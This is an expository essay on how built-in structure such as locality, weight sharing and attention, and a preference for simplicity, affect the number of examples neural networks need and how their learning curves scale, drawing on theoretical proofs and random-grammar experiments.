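A trained classifier can be used to compress a dataset's labels. If it gives the correct label a probability p, a suitable code can store that label in about −log₂ p bits. Listing the labels of 50,000 images in ten equally common classes directly takes about 166,000 bits. A classifier that always gives the correct label a probability of 90% reduces this to about 7,600 bits, which is a net saving if the classifier itself takes fewer than about 158,000 bits to describe. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and several tabular datasets in this way.

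Simplicity also limits how much worse a rule can do on new examples than on the training examples. In a slightly simplified form, the bound that Goldblum and colleagues use says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is now the number of training examples and K is the number of bits needed to specify the rule. For a rule of 1,000 bits and 50,000 examples, the last term is about 0.08 at 95% confidence. The number of rules that the network could have expressed does not appear in the formula. A flexible network can therefore generalise well if training tends to find simple rules.

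To test whether this preference holds across domains, Goldblum and colleagues converted tabular data on subjects such as airline delays into images, with one pixel per column, and trained a small convolutional network on them. Neighbouring pixels had no particular relation to each other, so locality and weight sharing were the wrong assumptions. The network still performed well, and the simplicity bound accounted for most of its performance.

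They found a similar preference for simplicity in language models. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula that generates it. Larger versions of GPT-3 assigned more probability than much smaller versions did to simple sequences, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from the formula (2 + i) × i. Untrained, randomly initialised GPT-2 models also produced simple sequences more often than chance would, and training on text strengthened this preference.

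The no-free-lunch theorem therefore does not justify specialised architectures. Such architectures may still need fewer examples, since the table experiment did not measure how many a better-suited network would have needed. Simplicity also depends on what a network can easily compute. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers do a fixed amount of computation on each input, so they cannot carry out many short algorithms that would generalise well.

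Their example of a single learner for small and large datasets also contains some built-in structure. They averaged the outputs of a Vision Transformer with those of GoogLeNet, a smaller network, and penalised reliance on the transformer. The combination did well both on the CIFAR datasets, where GoogLeNet is better, and on the larger ImageNet, where the transformer is better. But GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, so the learner's simpler option already had locality and weight sharing built in. The result is good evidence for soft preferences over hard constraints, but weaker evidence that a preference for simplicity can replace preferences designed for images.

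### Three claims about built-in structure

The case for learning from data combines three claims that can be true or false separately.

The boldest argument for learning structure from data is Sutton's claim about plateaus, that built-in structure eventually hurts performance. This follows if the structure is a hard constraint that is wrong for some of the data, such as a blue patch whose label depends on where it is in the picture. It could also be true if the assumption is correct but makes the network slow on available hardware. It does not follow if the assumption is correct and takes little compute, or if it is a soft preference that the network can override when the data contradict it.

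A milder claim is that built-in structure makes no difference once there is enough data, because a network without it learns the same regularities from examples and performs equally well. If so, convolution does no harm at large scale, and designers can keep or drop it as convenient.

The remaining claim is that pretraining can supply the same prior. On this view, a network still needs a preference, such as one for locality, before it is trained on a small dataset, but it can acquire that preference by training on other data. GPT-2 prefers simple sequences more strongly after training, which shows that data can change a network's preferences, and *Never Train from Scratch* (2023) argues that comparisons of long-sequence models are unfair without such pretraining. Even if the claim is true, convolution could still have a large advantage among networks trained from scratch. Pretraining also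 requires suitable data. A radiologist with 500 scans can start with a network pretrained on millions of photographs, but a physicist studying an unfamiliar field on a lattice may have no suitable pretrained network.

### Four shapes of learning curve

These claims predict different learning curves. Write the error of a model trained on N examples as

L = aN^(−α)

where a is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. On logarithmic axes, a sets the height of the line and α its steepness. Suppose a generic network follows L = 4N^(−0.25). Its error is 0.40 with 10,000 examples and 0.04 with 100 million. The table compares it with four imaginary networks that have built-in structure. The last two columns show how many times as many examples the generic network needs to match them.

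| Shape | Error of the structured network | Error at N = 10⁴ | Error at N = 10⁸ | Saving at 10⁴ | Saving at 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 2N^(−0.25) | 0.20 | 0.020 | 16× | 16× |
| Diverging | 4N^(−0.30) | 0.25 | 0.016 | 6.3× | 40× |
| Converging | 4N^(−0.25) − 200N^(−0.75) | 0.20 | 0.0398 | 16× | 1.02× |
| Crossing | 2N^(−0.20) | 0.32 | 0.050 | 2.5× | 0.4× |

In the parallel case, structure halves the constant a and leaves the exponent α unchanged. This halves the error, and with an exponent of 0.25 the generic network needs 2⁴ = 16 times as many examples to match it, at every scale. In the diverging case, structure improves α, so the saving keeps growing with more data. With fewer than about a million examples, the diverging network is worse than the parallel one, so a small experiment could easily lead researchers to pick the wrong design. In the crossing case, structure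 improves a but worsens α, and the generic network overtakes the structured one at N = 2²⁰, or about a million examples.

Diverging curves would be the best result for built-in structure, and parallel curves would still leave it a permanent advantage. The curves should converge if structure eventually makes no difference and cross if it eventually hurts. Gwern expects a general architecture to have a worse constant and a similar or better exponent. That fits parallel or crossing curves, so it is not quite the claim that biases stop mattering. If pretraining supplies the prior, there should be a gap between networks with and without built-in structure when they are trained from scratch, and little or no gap when they are pretrained.

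Researchers have reported all four shapes. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found parallel curves. Two kinds of recurrent network for predicting words both had an exponent of about 0.066, and two rather different speech recognisers both had an exponent of about 0.30. At 0.066, lowering a model's error by 10% has the same effect as training it on about five times the data. Neither comparison was between a convolutional network and a generic one, so a larger difference in inductive bias might still change the slope.

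Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that general mechanisms, such as the softmax formula, fix the scaling exponents of current language models, and that architecture and data change only the constants. They predict that the error that training can remove is inversely proportional to the sixth root of compute. If they are right, an architecture that halves the constant reduces this error as much as using 64 times the compute.

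In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures on text at several sizes and found that the ranking changed with size. The Evolved Transformer, which combines convolution with attention, predicted text slightly better than the standard transformer at the smallest size and worse at all the larger ones. A purely convolutional model was nearly level with the transformer at the smallest size and well behind it at the largest. The slope of a line fitted to performance against compute was 0.54 for the transformer and 0.32 for both the convolutional model and the MLP-Mixer. The MLP-Mixer arguably has less built-in structure than a transformer, so having fewer assumptions doesn't guarantee a better slope.

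Evidence of divergence is more recent. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) added layers to a transformer during training, partly on the idea that more depth helps to capture hierarchical structure. A standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to match the grown model at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10²¹. This contradicts Liu and Gore's view that architectural details do not change exponents, though the results cover a narrow range of compute and adding layers is very different from building in locality. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites a closer case, a study by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh of networks that predict the forces between atoms, in which building in the right symmetries changed the exponents for data, parameters and compute.

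*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) reports that convolutional networks resembled the primate visual system more closely than transformers did when data were limited, but that training on larger datasets reduced the difference. The comparison measured similarity to brain activity, which does not necessarily increase with accuracy.

Irreducible error, such as that caused by wrong test labels, can also create a false appearance of convergence. If both networks in the parallel case have an error floor of 0.05, their errors fall from 0.45 and 0.25 at 10,000 examples to 0.09 and 0.07 at 100 million. The curves seem to approach each other, but the generic network still needs 16 times as much data to reach the same error. The lines become parallel again only after subtracting the floor, and estimating the floor requires results over a wide range of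 N.

The shape can also depend on what the horizontal axis measures. A network that needs a tenth of the examples but 20 times the computation per example is ahead when N counts examples and behind when N counts arithmetic operations.

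## How many examples locality and weight sharing save in theory

It is hard to prove that convolution saves examples, because a fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one. If a convolutional network learns a task from 200 examples, so can a fully connected network constrained to act as that convolutional network throughout training, even if it would need a million without the constraint. A gap in the number of examples needed can therefore exist only for particular training methods, and a proof has to use some property of the methods people actually apply.

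### Rotating the pixels

*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) uses a property called orthogonal equivariance. An image of p pixels can be represented as a point in a space with p axes, one for the brightness of each pixel. An orthogonal matrix R rotates or reflects this space without changing any lengths or angles. Each pixel of the transformed image is usually a weighted mixture of all the original pixels, so the result looks like static rather than a picture turned on its side. A training method is orthogonally equivariant if applying the same R to every training and test image does not change its predictions, apart from variation due to random starting weights.

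Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. Linear regression is the simplest case. Let the columns of X be the training images, y their labels and w the weights. Each step replaces w with

w − ηX(Xᵀw − y)

where η sets the size of the step. Now rotate the images to RX and start from Rw instead of w. Rotation preserves dot products, so (RX)ᵀ(Rw) = Xᵀw, and the errors in the bracket are the same as before. The new step is therefore R times the old one. After any number of steps the weights are R times what they would have been, and the prediction for a rotated test image, (Rw) · (Rx), equals w · x. Starting from Rw instead of w doesn't matter if the initial weights are independent draws from one normal distribution centred on zero, because rotation leaves that distribution unchanged.

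The same argument works for each unit in the first layer of a deep fully connected network, and the later layers receive only the first layer's outputs. The argument fails for a convolutional network because rotation mixes distant pixels and destroys the neighbourhoods that the kernel is applied to.

A fully connected network trained this way learns a task exactly as well as it learns every rotated version of the task. Li and colleagues show how this increases the number of examples needed, using images of p pixels that are zero everywhere except at one pixel, which is +1 or −1. The label is the sign of that pixel. Because of the equivariance, the prediction for a test image can depend only on its dot products with the training images. With fewer than p/2 training examples, at least half of the possible test images have their non-zero pixel where no training image had one. Their dot products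 with the training images are all zero whichever sign the pixel has, so the network does no better than chance on them, and its overall error is at least 1/4. A convolutional network that applies one shared weight everywhere and adds up the results needs only one example, because it only has to learn that the weight should be positive.

In their main theorem, the pixels are independent random noise, and the label records whether the first or the second half of the image has the larger sum of squares. A suitable two-layer convolutional network learns this from a fixed number of examples, however large the image. Any orthogonally equivariant method needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as p², where p is the number of pixels, because the task has so many rotated versions. Some of these correspond to the rotations of a space with p/2 dimensions, and specifying one such rotation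 takes (p/2)(p/2 − 1)/2 angles, or 130,816 for an image of 1,024 pixels. Each label supplies at most one bit of information, so the number of examples has to grow with the number of angles.

The sum-of-squares task is hard for every orthogonally equivariant method. A technique Andrew Ng introduced in 2004 could show only that each training method has some hard task, and a task that is hard with one step size might be easy with another. Li and colleagues also tested a version of the task on colour images, with labels that compared the first colour channel with the second. Convolutional networks with ten channels consistently beat fully connected networks with thousands of units per layer, both on random noise and on photographs from CIFAR-10.

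A related theorem shows that the saving persists as the target error falls. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the squared pixels, with arbitrary weights. To reach an error of ε, a fully connected network needs at least on the order of p²/ε examples, while a convolutional network needs about p/ε, apart from a logarithmic factor. The fully connected network therefore needs roughly p times as many examples or more, whether the target is 10% error or 0.1%, so the two learning curves don't converge on logarithmic axes.

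Plain gradient descent is orthogonally equivariant, with or without momentum and a penalty on squared weights. Adam and AdaGrad, popular variants that adjust the step size separately for each weight, are only permutation equivariant, which means that scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way makes no difference. Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap for these methods. In their task, the input is a row of p pixels, two of which are white, and the network must determine whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. Suppose a test image has white pixels at positions 50 and 51, and no training image had a white pixel at 51 or 52. Swapping positions 51 and 52 leaves the training set unchanged but turns the adjacent pair into a separated one. A permutation equivariant method must treat the two images alike, so it gets one of them wrong.

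Such a method needs at least p/10 examples to reduce its average error to 25%, which is 103 examples for a row of 1,024 pixels. A convolutional network that fits its training examples perfectly needs nine examples for a 99% chance of learning the task without error, whatever the length of the row. This is probably the more relevant result for current practice, since Adam and its relatives are widely used.

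### Locality and computing time

*Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, by Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, proves a gap in the computation needed for learning rather than in the number of examples. The input is a string of p random bits, and the label depends on about log₂ p consecutive bits at an unknown position. With 1,000 bits, the label might be the parity of ten consecutive bits, meaning whether an odd or even number of them are 1.

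Ten bits can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. A convolutional network with several times that many random kernels will almost certainly have kernels that match each pattern, so training is mostly a matter of finding which patterns matter and where. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that gradient descent can do this with a network size and training time that grow only as a fixed power of p.

A fully connected network starts training with no built-in preference for ten neighbouring bits over ten scattered ones, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten bits from 1,000. The parities of different sets of bits are uncorrelated, so only a few of them can noticeably affect the gradient for any one weight. Averaged over random starts, the squared gradient for each weight is below 4 × 10⁻²². Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conclude that gradient descent gets stuck at the start unless the network is impractically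 large. This conclusion depends on the limited precision of computers, and it doesn't set a minimum number of examples.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's proof for convolutional networks never uses weight sharing, so locally connected networks have the same guarantee. Their experiments supported this. The inputs were rows of handwritten digits, and the label was the parity of the middle three. Convolutional and locally connected networks did well at every length, and the locally connected ones were clearly better. Fully connected networks got worse as the rows grew and were at chance level with 19 digits. When the label depended instead on the first, middle and last digits, the fully connected network did much better than the other two on short rows, and all three did poorly on long rows.

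They also compared convolutional and fully connected networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10. The convolutional networks did better at every number of parameters, so having fewer weights can't fully explain their advantage.

They also argue that an automatic search for a good architecture would not help. If someone scrambles the bits and keeps the order secret, finding the ten relevant bits becomes the general problem of finding any ten relevant bits among 1,000, for which they knew of no efficient method. But this argument relies on the bits being independent. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are correlated, so a learner could work out much of the pixels' arrangement from unlabelled images.

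### A signal in one of k patches

Weight sharing is attractive for photographs because a pattern can appear anywhere against an irrelevant background. Neither the sum-of-squares task nor the bit-string task has this property. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, designed a task that does and used it to measure the effects of locality and weight sharing separately.

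Each image consists of k patches of d numbers each. The signal is a fixed list of d numbers whose squares add up to one, and the network is not given this list. Each example has a random label, +1 or −1. One randomly chosen patch contains the signal multiplied by the label, and the other patches contain zeros. Independent noise of variance σ² is then added to every number in the image. The network has to recover the label, which is like deciding whether a field of static contains a certain small shape or its photographic negative.

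All three networks in the comparison have one hidden layer of k units and add up the units' outputs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs zero if the sum lies between −b and b, and otherwise outputs the sum moved towards zero by b. This threshold removes weak responses to noise. The networks differ only in their connections.

| Network | Each unit reads | Weights | Examples needed | With k = d = 100 |
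|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | One patch, with shared weights | d | About k + d are enough | 200 |
| Locally connected | One patch, with its own weights | kd | At least kd | At least 10,000 |
| Fully connected | The whole image | k²d | At least k²d | At least 1,000,000 |

The counts ignore constants, logarithmic factors and the noise variance. The two minimums apply to any training method with the right equivariance, and the convolutional network's figure comes from a version of gradient descent.

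The factor d comes from learning the signal, which consists of d unknown numbers observed through noise. Estimating them to a fixed accuracy takes a number of examples proportional to σ²d.

A locally connected network has to learn the signal separately in each of the k patches. An image with the signal in the bottom right corner doesn't help train the detector for the top left corner. Each patch contains the signal in only one image out of k, so n examples give each detector about n/k useful ones. Each detector needs at least on the order of σ²d useful examples, so n must be at least on the order of σ²kd. The formal proof uses a weaker form of equivariance, in which R can rotate the contents of each patch separately but can't mix patches. The network would do equally well if every patch had its own unrelated signal, and then knowing the other signals wouldn't help it learn the last one. The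 same factor appears in Mori and Weber's model, where a network with P positions needed P times as many examples without weight sharing.

A fully connected network has no built-in information about where the patches are, so it needs more examples by another factor of k. For this network, the signal in each patch is a direction in the space of all kd pixel values. Even after it has found k − 1 of these directions, the last could be any direction at right angles to them, which leaves kd − k + 1 dimensions to search. Estimating each direction therefore takes about σ²kd useful examples instead of σ²d. Only one image in k is useful for a given direction, so the total is about σ²k²d.

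The extra k in the total for convolutional networks comes from the way Lahoti and colleagues analyse training. Without it the total would be σ²d, as one might expect when every image trains the same detector, wherever the signal is. In the first step of training, the detector can't yet separate signal from background, so the noise from all k patches goes into the update and the detector points only weakly towards the signal. The threshold b is then high enough to filter out the patches that contain only noise. In the second step, the network learns from the remaining patches, and the detector comes close to the true signal. Lahoti and colleagues describe the extra k as an artefact of this analysis, although they suggest that gradient descent may really need the additional examples.

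They also prove that a locally connected network can learn the task from about k(k + d) examples, or 20,000 when k and d are both 100. Locality therefore reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of at least 50 compared with the fully connected network, and weight sharing reduces it by at least another factor of 50. In general, each factor is at least kd/(k + d), which depends on how the image is divided into patches. A 32-by-32 image cut into 4-by-4 patches has k = 64 and d = 16, so each factor is at least 12.8.

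These ratios are a better guide than the counts. Most of the theorems require σ to be no more than about 1/√k, which is 0.1 when k is 100. The noise variance is then at most 0.01, and including it would divide every count in the table by at least 100. But even without noise, a locally connected network needs on the order of k examples, because each detector has to receive the signal at least once. The formal results include a minimum of 40 times k examples, or 4,000 here, for both the locally connected and the fully connected network. If the noise is low enough for that minimum to apply to both, the theorems no longer guarantee that locality saves any examples. The ratios are also proved only for large k and d, so the example with both set to 100 shows how the factors multiply but does not predict the result of any particular experiment.

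### From artificial tasks to photographs

The patch task is still far simpler than recognising objects. The signal always has the same form and lines up exactly with a patch, while a cat in a photograph can change its pose and straddle patch boundaries. The background is independent noise, without the correlations of real images. Lahoti and colleagues leave images with several signals and deeper networks to future work. Because their networks have a single hidden layer, they cannot build larger patterns from smaller ones, so the results do not cover hierarchy.

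Their theorems also give the number of examples needed to reach one fixed level of error. A network that needs 50 times fewer examples at that level might have a larger or smaller advantage at a lower one, so the results don't determine the scaling exponent. Li and colleagues' theorem about weighted sums of squares covers every level of error, but its inputs are pure noise.

### Theorems that include attention

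These gaps are all between convolutional and fully connected networks. They do not carry over to self-attention, because the proofs depend on a fully connected first layer, which a Vision Transformer does not have. In Lahoti and colleagues' task the patches don't overlap, so their convolutional layer applies the same weights to each patch, as the first layer of a Vision Transformer does. A Vision Transformer whose patches matched the task's would therefore have both locality and weight sharing, the features that save examples there. The theorems don't establish how many examples it would need, but the reasoning that multiplies the fully connected network's requirement by k² does not apply to it.

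Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, prove a gap in favor of attention. The input is a sequence of N vectors of d numbers each. Each position also comes with a list of q other positions, and the correct output at that position depends only on the vectors at those q positions. The lists change from one input to the next. A document in which each sentence has a footnote referring to another sentence would have a similar structure, with q = 1.

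A one-layer transformer with q heads can learn this task from a number of examples that hardly depends on N. With fewer than q heads, it can't learn the task however many examples it sees. A recurrent network, which reads the sequence in order and keeps a running memory, needs a number of examples that grows as some power of N. A network with a fully connected first layer needs at least Nd examples, even if every position has the same list and the later layers use convolution or attention.

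The fully connected result has a simple form. When q = 1 and the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the chosen vector, the error after n examples is at least

1 − n/(Nd)

on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. With 1,000 vectors of ten numbers each, 5,000 examples still leave an error of at least 0.5. Training with a penalty on squared weights makes each unit's first-layer weights a combination of the training inputs. With n examples, these combinations cover at most n of the Nd possible directions, and the network can't respond to anything in the rest.

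The guarantee for the transformer is weaker in that it assumes training finds the best-fitting weights below a certain size. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent finds them. They also give each position a convenient code for the places on its list, which a real model would have to learn in earlier layers. Their experiments, which used a variant of Adam and lists with one entry, were still encouraging. Fully connected and recurrent networks needed many more examples as the sequence grew, and the transformer's trained attention weights matched the ones in the proof.

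*Transformer Learns Optimal Variable Selection in Group-Sparse Classification* (2025) considers labels that depend on only one group of the input variables. It shows that a one-layer transformer that has already learned one such task can learn a related one from fewer examples than the standard guarantee for logistic regression requires. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (2025) shows a saving in parameters, rather than examples, for the parity of a few bits. The number of parameters a transformer needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length, whereas a fully connected network needs a number at least proportional to the length. Researchers are still studying how the number of examples a transformer needs depends on the input's length. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) notes that the length might be expected not to matter,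 since the same weights serve inputs of any length, but that earlier guarantees of this kind relied on limits on the size of the weights.

The baselines in these comparisons are fully connected networks, recurrent networks and logistic regression, so the results do not measure whether convolution needs more or fewer examples than attention. Convolution would probably be a handicap on the task with lists of positions. A convolutional network can't use a vector outside its receptive field, and a kernel wide enough to reach every position would still apply the same weights at the same offsets in every input, even though the offsets that matter change from one input to the next.

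## Convolution and attention on data with a hidden hierarchy

Researchers can directly compare convolution and attention on hierarchical data by using strings generated from a random grammar, because they know each string's hidden structure and can calculate how many examples are needed to find it. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) compared deep convolutional networks with transformers on such strings. The convolutional networks had the better scaling exponent, so their advantage grew as training went on.

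### A random grammar on a fixed tree

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced this grammar, called the Random Hierarchy Model, in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. Four numbers define it: v, m, s and L. Each level of the hierarchy has its own vocabulary of v symbols. Each symbol above the bottom level has m rules, and each rule replaces it with a particular sequence of s symbols from the level below. L rounds of replacement turn one symbol at the top into a string of sᴸ visible symbols, called tokens.

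The rules are drawn at random once and stay fixed for every string and position. No two symbols can produce the same sequence, so a sequence always determines its parent. Here is a small grammar with v = 3, m = 2, s = 2 and L = 2.

| Top symbol | Becomes | Middle symbol | Becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pq or rr | p | 12 or 33 |
| B | qp or pr | q | 21 or 13 |
| C | qq or rp | r | 22 or 31 |

To generate a string, we pick a top symbol at random, say B, and then one of its two rules, say pr. If p becomes 12 and r becomes 31, the string is 1231. If p becomes 33 instead, the string is 3331, but the hidden symbols above it are the same, so the pairs 12 and 33 are synonyms.

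Only six of the nine possible pairs are grammatical at each level. In general, the grammatical share of sequences is f = m/vˢ⁻¹, which is 2/3 here. This toy grammar produces 24 strings, but one with v = 16, m = 4, s = 2 and L = 4 produces about 17 billion strings of 16 tokens, far too many to memorise.

### Inferring hidden symbols from correlations

The learner must predict the last token of a string from all the others. It never sees the hidden symbols, but it can infer them from how strings end. In the toy grammar, half of the strings that begin with 12 or 33 end in 1, half of those that begin with 21 or 13 end in 3, and half of those that begin with 22 or 31 end in 2. A learner that counts endings can therefore sort the six pairs into three groups, which correspond to p, q and r.

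This works because the rest of the string depends on a pair only through its parent. Once p is fixed, whether it becomes 12 or 33 doesn't affect the other tokens. With more levels, the learner can replace each pair with the name of its group and look for correlations again, one level up.

The counts are noisy when examples are few, and the correlations weaken with distance in the tree. Each rule on the path between a pair and the last token is a choice among m alternatives, and averaging over them weakens the correlation. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) state in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* that each unresolved rule on the path multiplies the number of examples needed by m.

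### Examples needed at each depth

The calculation compares the size of a correlation with the size of the noise. A particular grammatical sequence appears at a given place with probability of about 1/(vm), and the last token has a particular value with probability of about 1/v. After P examples, the measured frequency of the two together has a sampling variance of about

1 / (v²mP)

The true correlation is the difference between this joint frequency and the frequency expected if the two were independent. Across random grammars it averages zero, with a variance of about

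(1 − f) / (v³mʳ⁺¹)

where r is the number of rules on the path from the sequence to the last token. The correlation stands out from the noise when

P > v·mʳ / (1 − f)

The factor 1 − f is there because correlations vanish when every sequence is grammatical. All strings are then equally likely, so the data have no structure to learn.

It remains to count the rules. Let depth 1 be the hidden symbols just above the tokens, depth 2 the level above those, and so on. For the sequence nearest to the last token, the path has three rules: the one that produced the sequence, the one that produced the last token, and the one that produced both of their parents. Sequences that join the last token's branch one level higher have two more rules on the path, one on each side. A learner that has to work out the synonyms separately at each position therefore needs

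v·m^(2ℓ+1) / (1 − f)

examples to reach depth ℓ.

A convolutional network can take a shortcut. The grammar uses the same rules at every position, and so does a kernel. Once the kernel has learned which sequences are synonyms close to the last token, where the correlations are strongest, it can decode sequences everywhere else. The network can then correlate the last token with sequences of hidden symbols instead of sequences of tokens, which shortens one side of the path. What remains is the rule that produced the hidden sequence, the rule at the top of the path, and ℓ rules down to the last token. The requirement falls to

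v·m^(ℓ+2) / (1 − f)

Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (*How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, 2025) had already derived this condition for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise. They found that a model trained on an intermediate amount of data produces strings that are coherent over short stretches but not as a whole.

Cagnetta and colleagues predicted that transformers would follow the slower formula and convolutional networks the faster one. The table gives the values of both formulas for v = 16, m = 4 and s = 2, where f = 4/16 = 0.25. It also shows how many preceding tokens the learner can use at each depth.

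| Depth | Usable context | Transformer | Convolutional network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 tokens | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 tokens | 22,000 | 5,500 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 tokens | 350,000 | 22,000 | 16 |

The formulas leave out constant factors, so the ratios are more informative than the counts. They also assume that a network finds a hidden symbol as soon as the relevant correlation is detectable. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) have since proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models* that deep convolutional networks can learn the model level by level, though the proof is for training on strings labelled with their top symbol rather than training to predict the last token.

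Deriving a scaling exponent from the number of examples also requires knowing how much each level improves the prediction. A wrong candidate for the last token remains only if it fits a grammatical sequence at every level the learner can decode, and the probability that it fits is about f at each level. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) gives a formula for the average number of candidates left. With 16 possible tokens, 4.7 candidates remain after one token of context, 2.0 after three, 1.4 after seven and 1.3 after fifteen.

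The excess loss, meaning the loss above the best achievable value, therefore falls roughly as f^ℓ. A transformer reaches a depth of about log P / (2 log m) after P examples, and a convolutional network reaches about log P / log m. Substituting these depths gives

transformer: excess loss ∝ P^(log f / (2 log m))

convolutional network: excess loss ∝ P^(log f / log m)

With f = 1/4 and m = 4, the excess loss falls as P^(−1/2) for the transformer and as P^(−1) for the convolutional network. Cutting it to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many examples for the transformer and ten times as many for the convolutional network. Other values of v and m change both exponents, but the convolutional one is always twice as large.

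### Training the two architectures

Cagnetta and colleagues tested these predictions on strings of 16 tokens from grammars with L = 4 and s = 2. The convolutional network and the transformer each had four layers. The convolutional network's kernels read two inputs at a time without overlapping, so each layer matched one level of the tree. The transformer had 16 attention heads per layer and a learned vector for each position in the string. Every training step used 128 newly generated strings, so the number of examples was proportional to the number of steps, and there was no fixed training set to memorise.

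The loss fell in steps, leveling off near the best value achievable with a certain amount of context, then dropping as the network began to use the next level of the tree. The overall slopes agreed with the two formulas for several combinations of v and m. With v = 16 and m = 4, the convolutional network's loss fell much faster than the transformer's.

The convolutional networks used plain stochastic gradient descent and the transformers used Adam, so the optimiser could have explained the difference in exponents. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore also trained a transformer with plain gradient descent. It learned later than the Adam version by a constant factor, but its excess loss fell with the same slope, so the optimiser did not account for the difference.

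Two tests checked whether the networks represented the hidden symbols. The first replaced a hidden symbol with a random one and regenerated the tokens below it. The second kept the symbol and redrew only the rule it used, which swaps one synonym for another. As training reached each level, the last layer's output became sensitive to changes of symbol but almost insensitive to changes of rule. This happened in both architectures, so the transformer learned the same kind of hierarchy as the convolutional network, but from more examples.

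### Locality without weight sharing

A convolutional network has both locality and weight sharing, and either could explain its better exponent. To separate their effects, Cagnetta and colleagues trained a locally connected network on a grammar with v = 24 and m = 6. Its units took the same pairs as input as the convolutional network's, so the same information about the tree was built into both networks.

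The first two drops in loss came at similar times for the two networks. The third drop came noticeably later for the locally connected network, and the fourth took longer still. From the third drop onwards, its loss curve overlapped the transformer's when the number of training steps was rescaled by a constant factor.

This matches the formulas, which both give v·m³/(1 − f) at depth 1, so sharing doesn't reduce the data needed there. At greater depths, the network without sharing has to learn the synonyms at distant positions from their own weak correlations with the last token. For this grammar, the formulas imply that it needs 6 times as much training data at depth 2 and 36 times as much at depth 3. Knowing which tokens belong together can shift the learning curve, but here only weight sharing made it steeper.

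Weight sharing matters less in Mori and Weber's model, where it speeds up learning only by a constant factor. They also find that correlations between positions can reduce this advantage. With learning rates tuned to the length of training, the locally connected network is ahead early on and the convolutional network is ahead later. Mori and Weber cite a 2021 result by Favero and colleagues on kernel regression, which uses fixed features, where locality rather than translation invariance determined the exponent.

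These results are compatible because the tasks differ. In Mori and Weber's task, the network that generates the labels has one hidden layer, so there is only one kernel to learn and weight sharing helps only once. In the Random Hierarchy Model, decoding one level makes the next easier, and the saving is multiplied by m at each level. Kernel regression does not learn new features, so it cannot build on what it has decoded. So whether weight sharing changes the exponent depends on both the data and how the network learns.

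### Why the transformer's shared weights did not help

The transformer did not reuse what it learned near the end of a string, even though self-attention also shares its weights across positions. Cagnetta and colleagues did not isolate the reason, but their set-up suggests several possibilities.

One is that attention in this transformer has to learn which tokens belong together from 16 separate position vectors. It can learn that positions 13 and 14 form a pair without learning that positions 1 and 2 do. Relative position encodings would let it reuse an offset, but the offset alone is not enough, because a token's partner is on its right if the token comes first in the pair and on its left if it comes second.

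The transformers also lacked feedforward layers, the small networks that normally process each position between attention layers. In the toy grammar, a pair that starts with 1 comes from p if the next token is 2 and from q if it is 3, so the parent depends on the combination. A feedforward layer could learn to recognise such combinations and apply the same function at every position. Without one, the attention layers have to recognise them. Cagnetta and colleagues found stable results when they varied the number of heads and the width, but did not report a version with feedforward layers.

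The training task may matter even more. The networks were trained to predict only the last token, so tokens at the start of the string were always far from the target. Language models normally predict a token at every position, so each pair is close to some target. A network could then learn the synonyms at every position from strong, three-rule correlations, even if it shared nothing between positions.

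An experiment by Korchinski and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained an eight-layer transformer, with feedforward layers and learned position vectors, to fill in tokens masked at random throughout the string. The grammars had v = 16, s = 2, L = 4 and between three and seven rules per symbol. The number of examples needed grew as v·m⁵, which matches what Cagnetta and colleagues derived for convolutional networks at depth 3, the deepest level below the top symbol. Their transformer formula gives v·m⁷ at that depth. Attention can therefore achieve the better scaling on this kind of data. The comparison doesn't show which change was responsible, since the task, the feedforward layers and the network size all differed. The experiment also used only one random seed.

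Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, examined the internals of a transformer with feedforward layers, trained to predict the next token at every position in 32-token strings from a grammar with v = 32 and m = 8. It also learned the hierarchy in stages. In its first layer, the second position of each pair encoded the pair's parent all along the string. The second layer had a similar pattern that repeated every four tokens, though layers matched levels less cleanly higher up. So this transformer ended up decoding pairs in the same way at every position. Cagnetta and Acevedo did not measure whether it had learned the rule once or many times.

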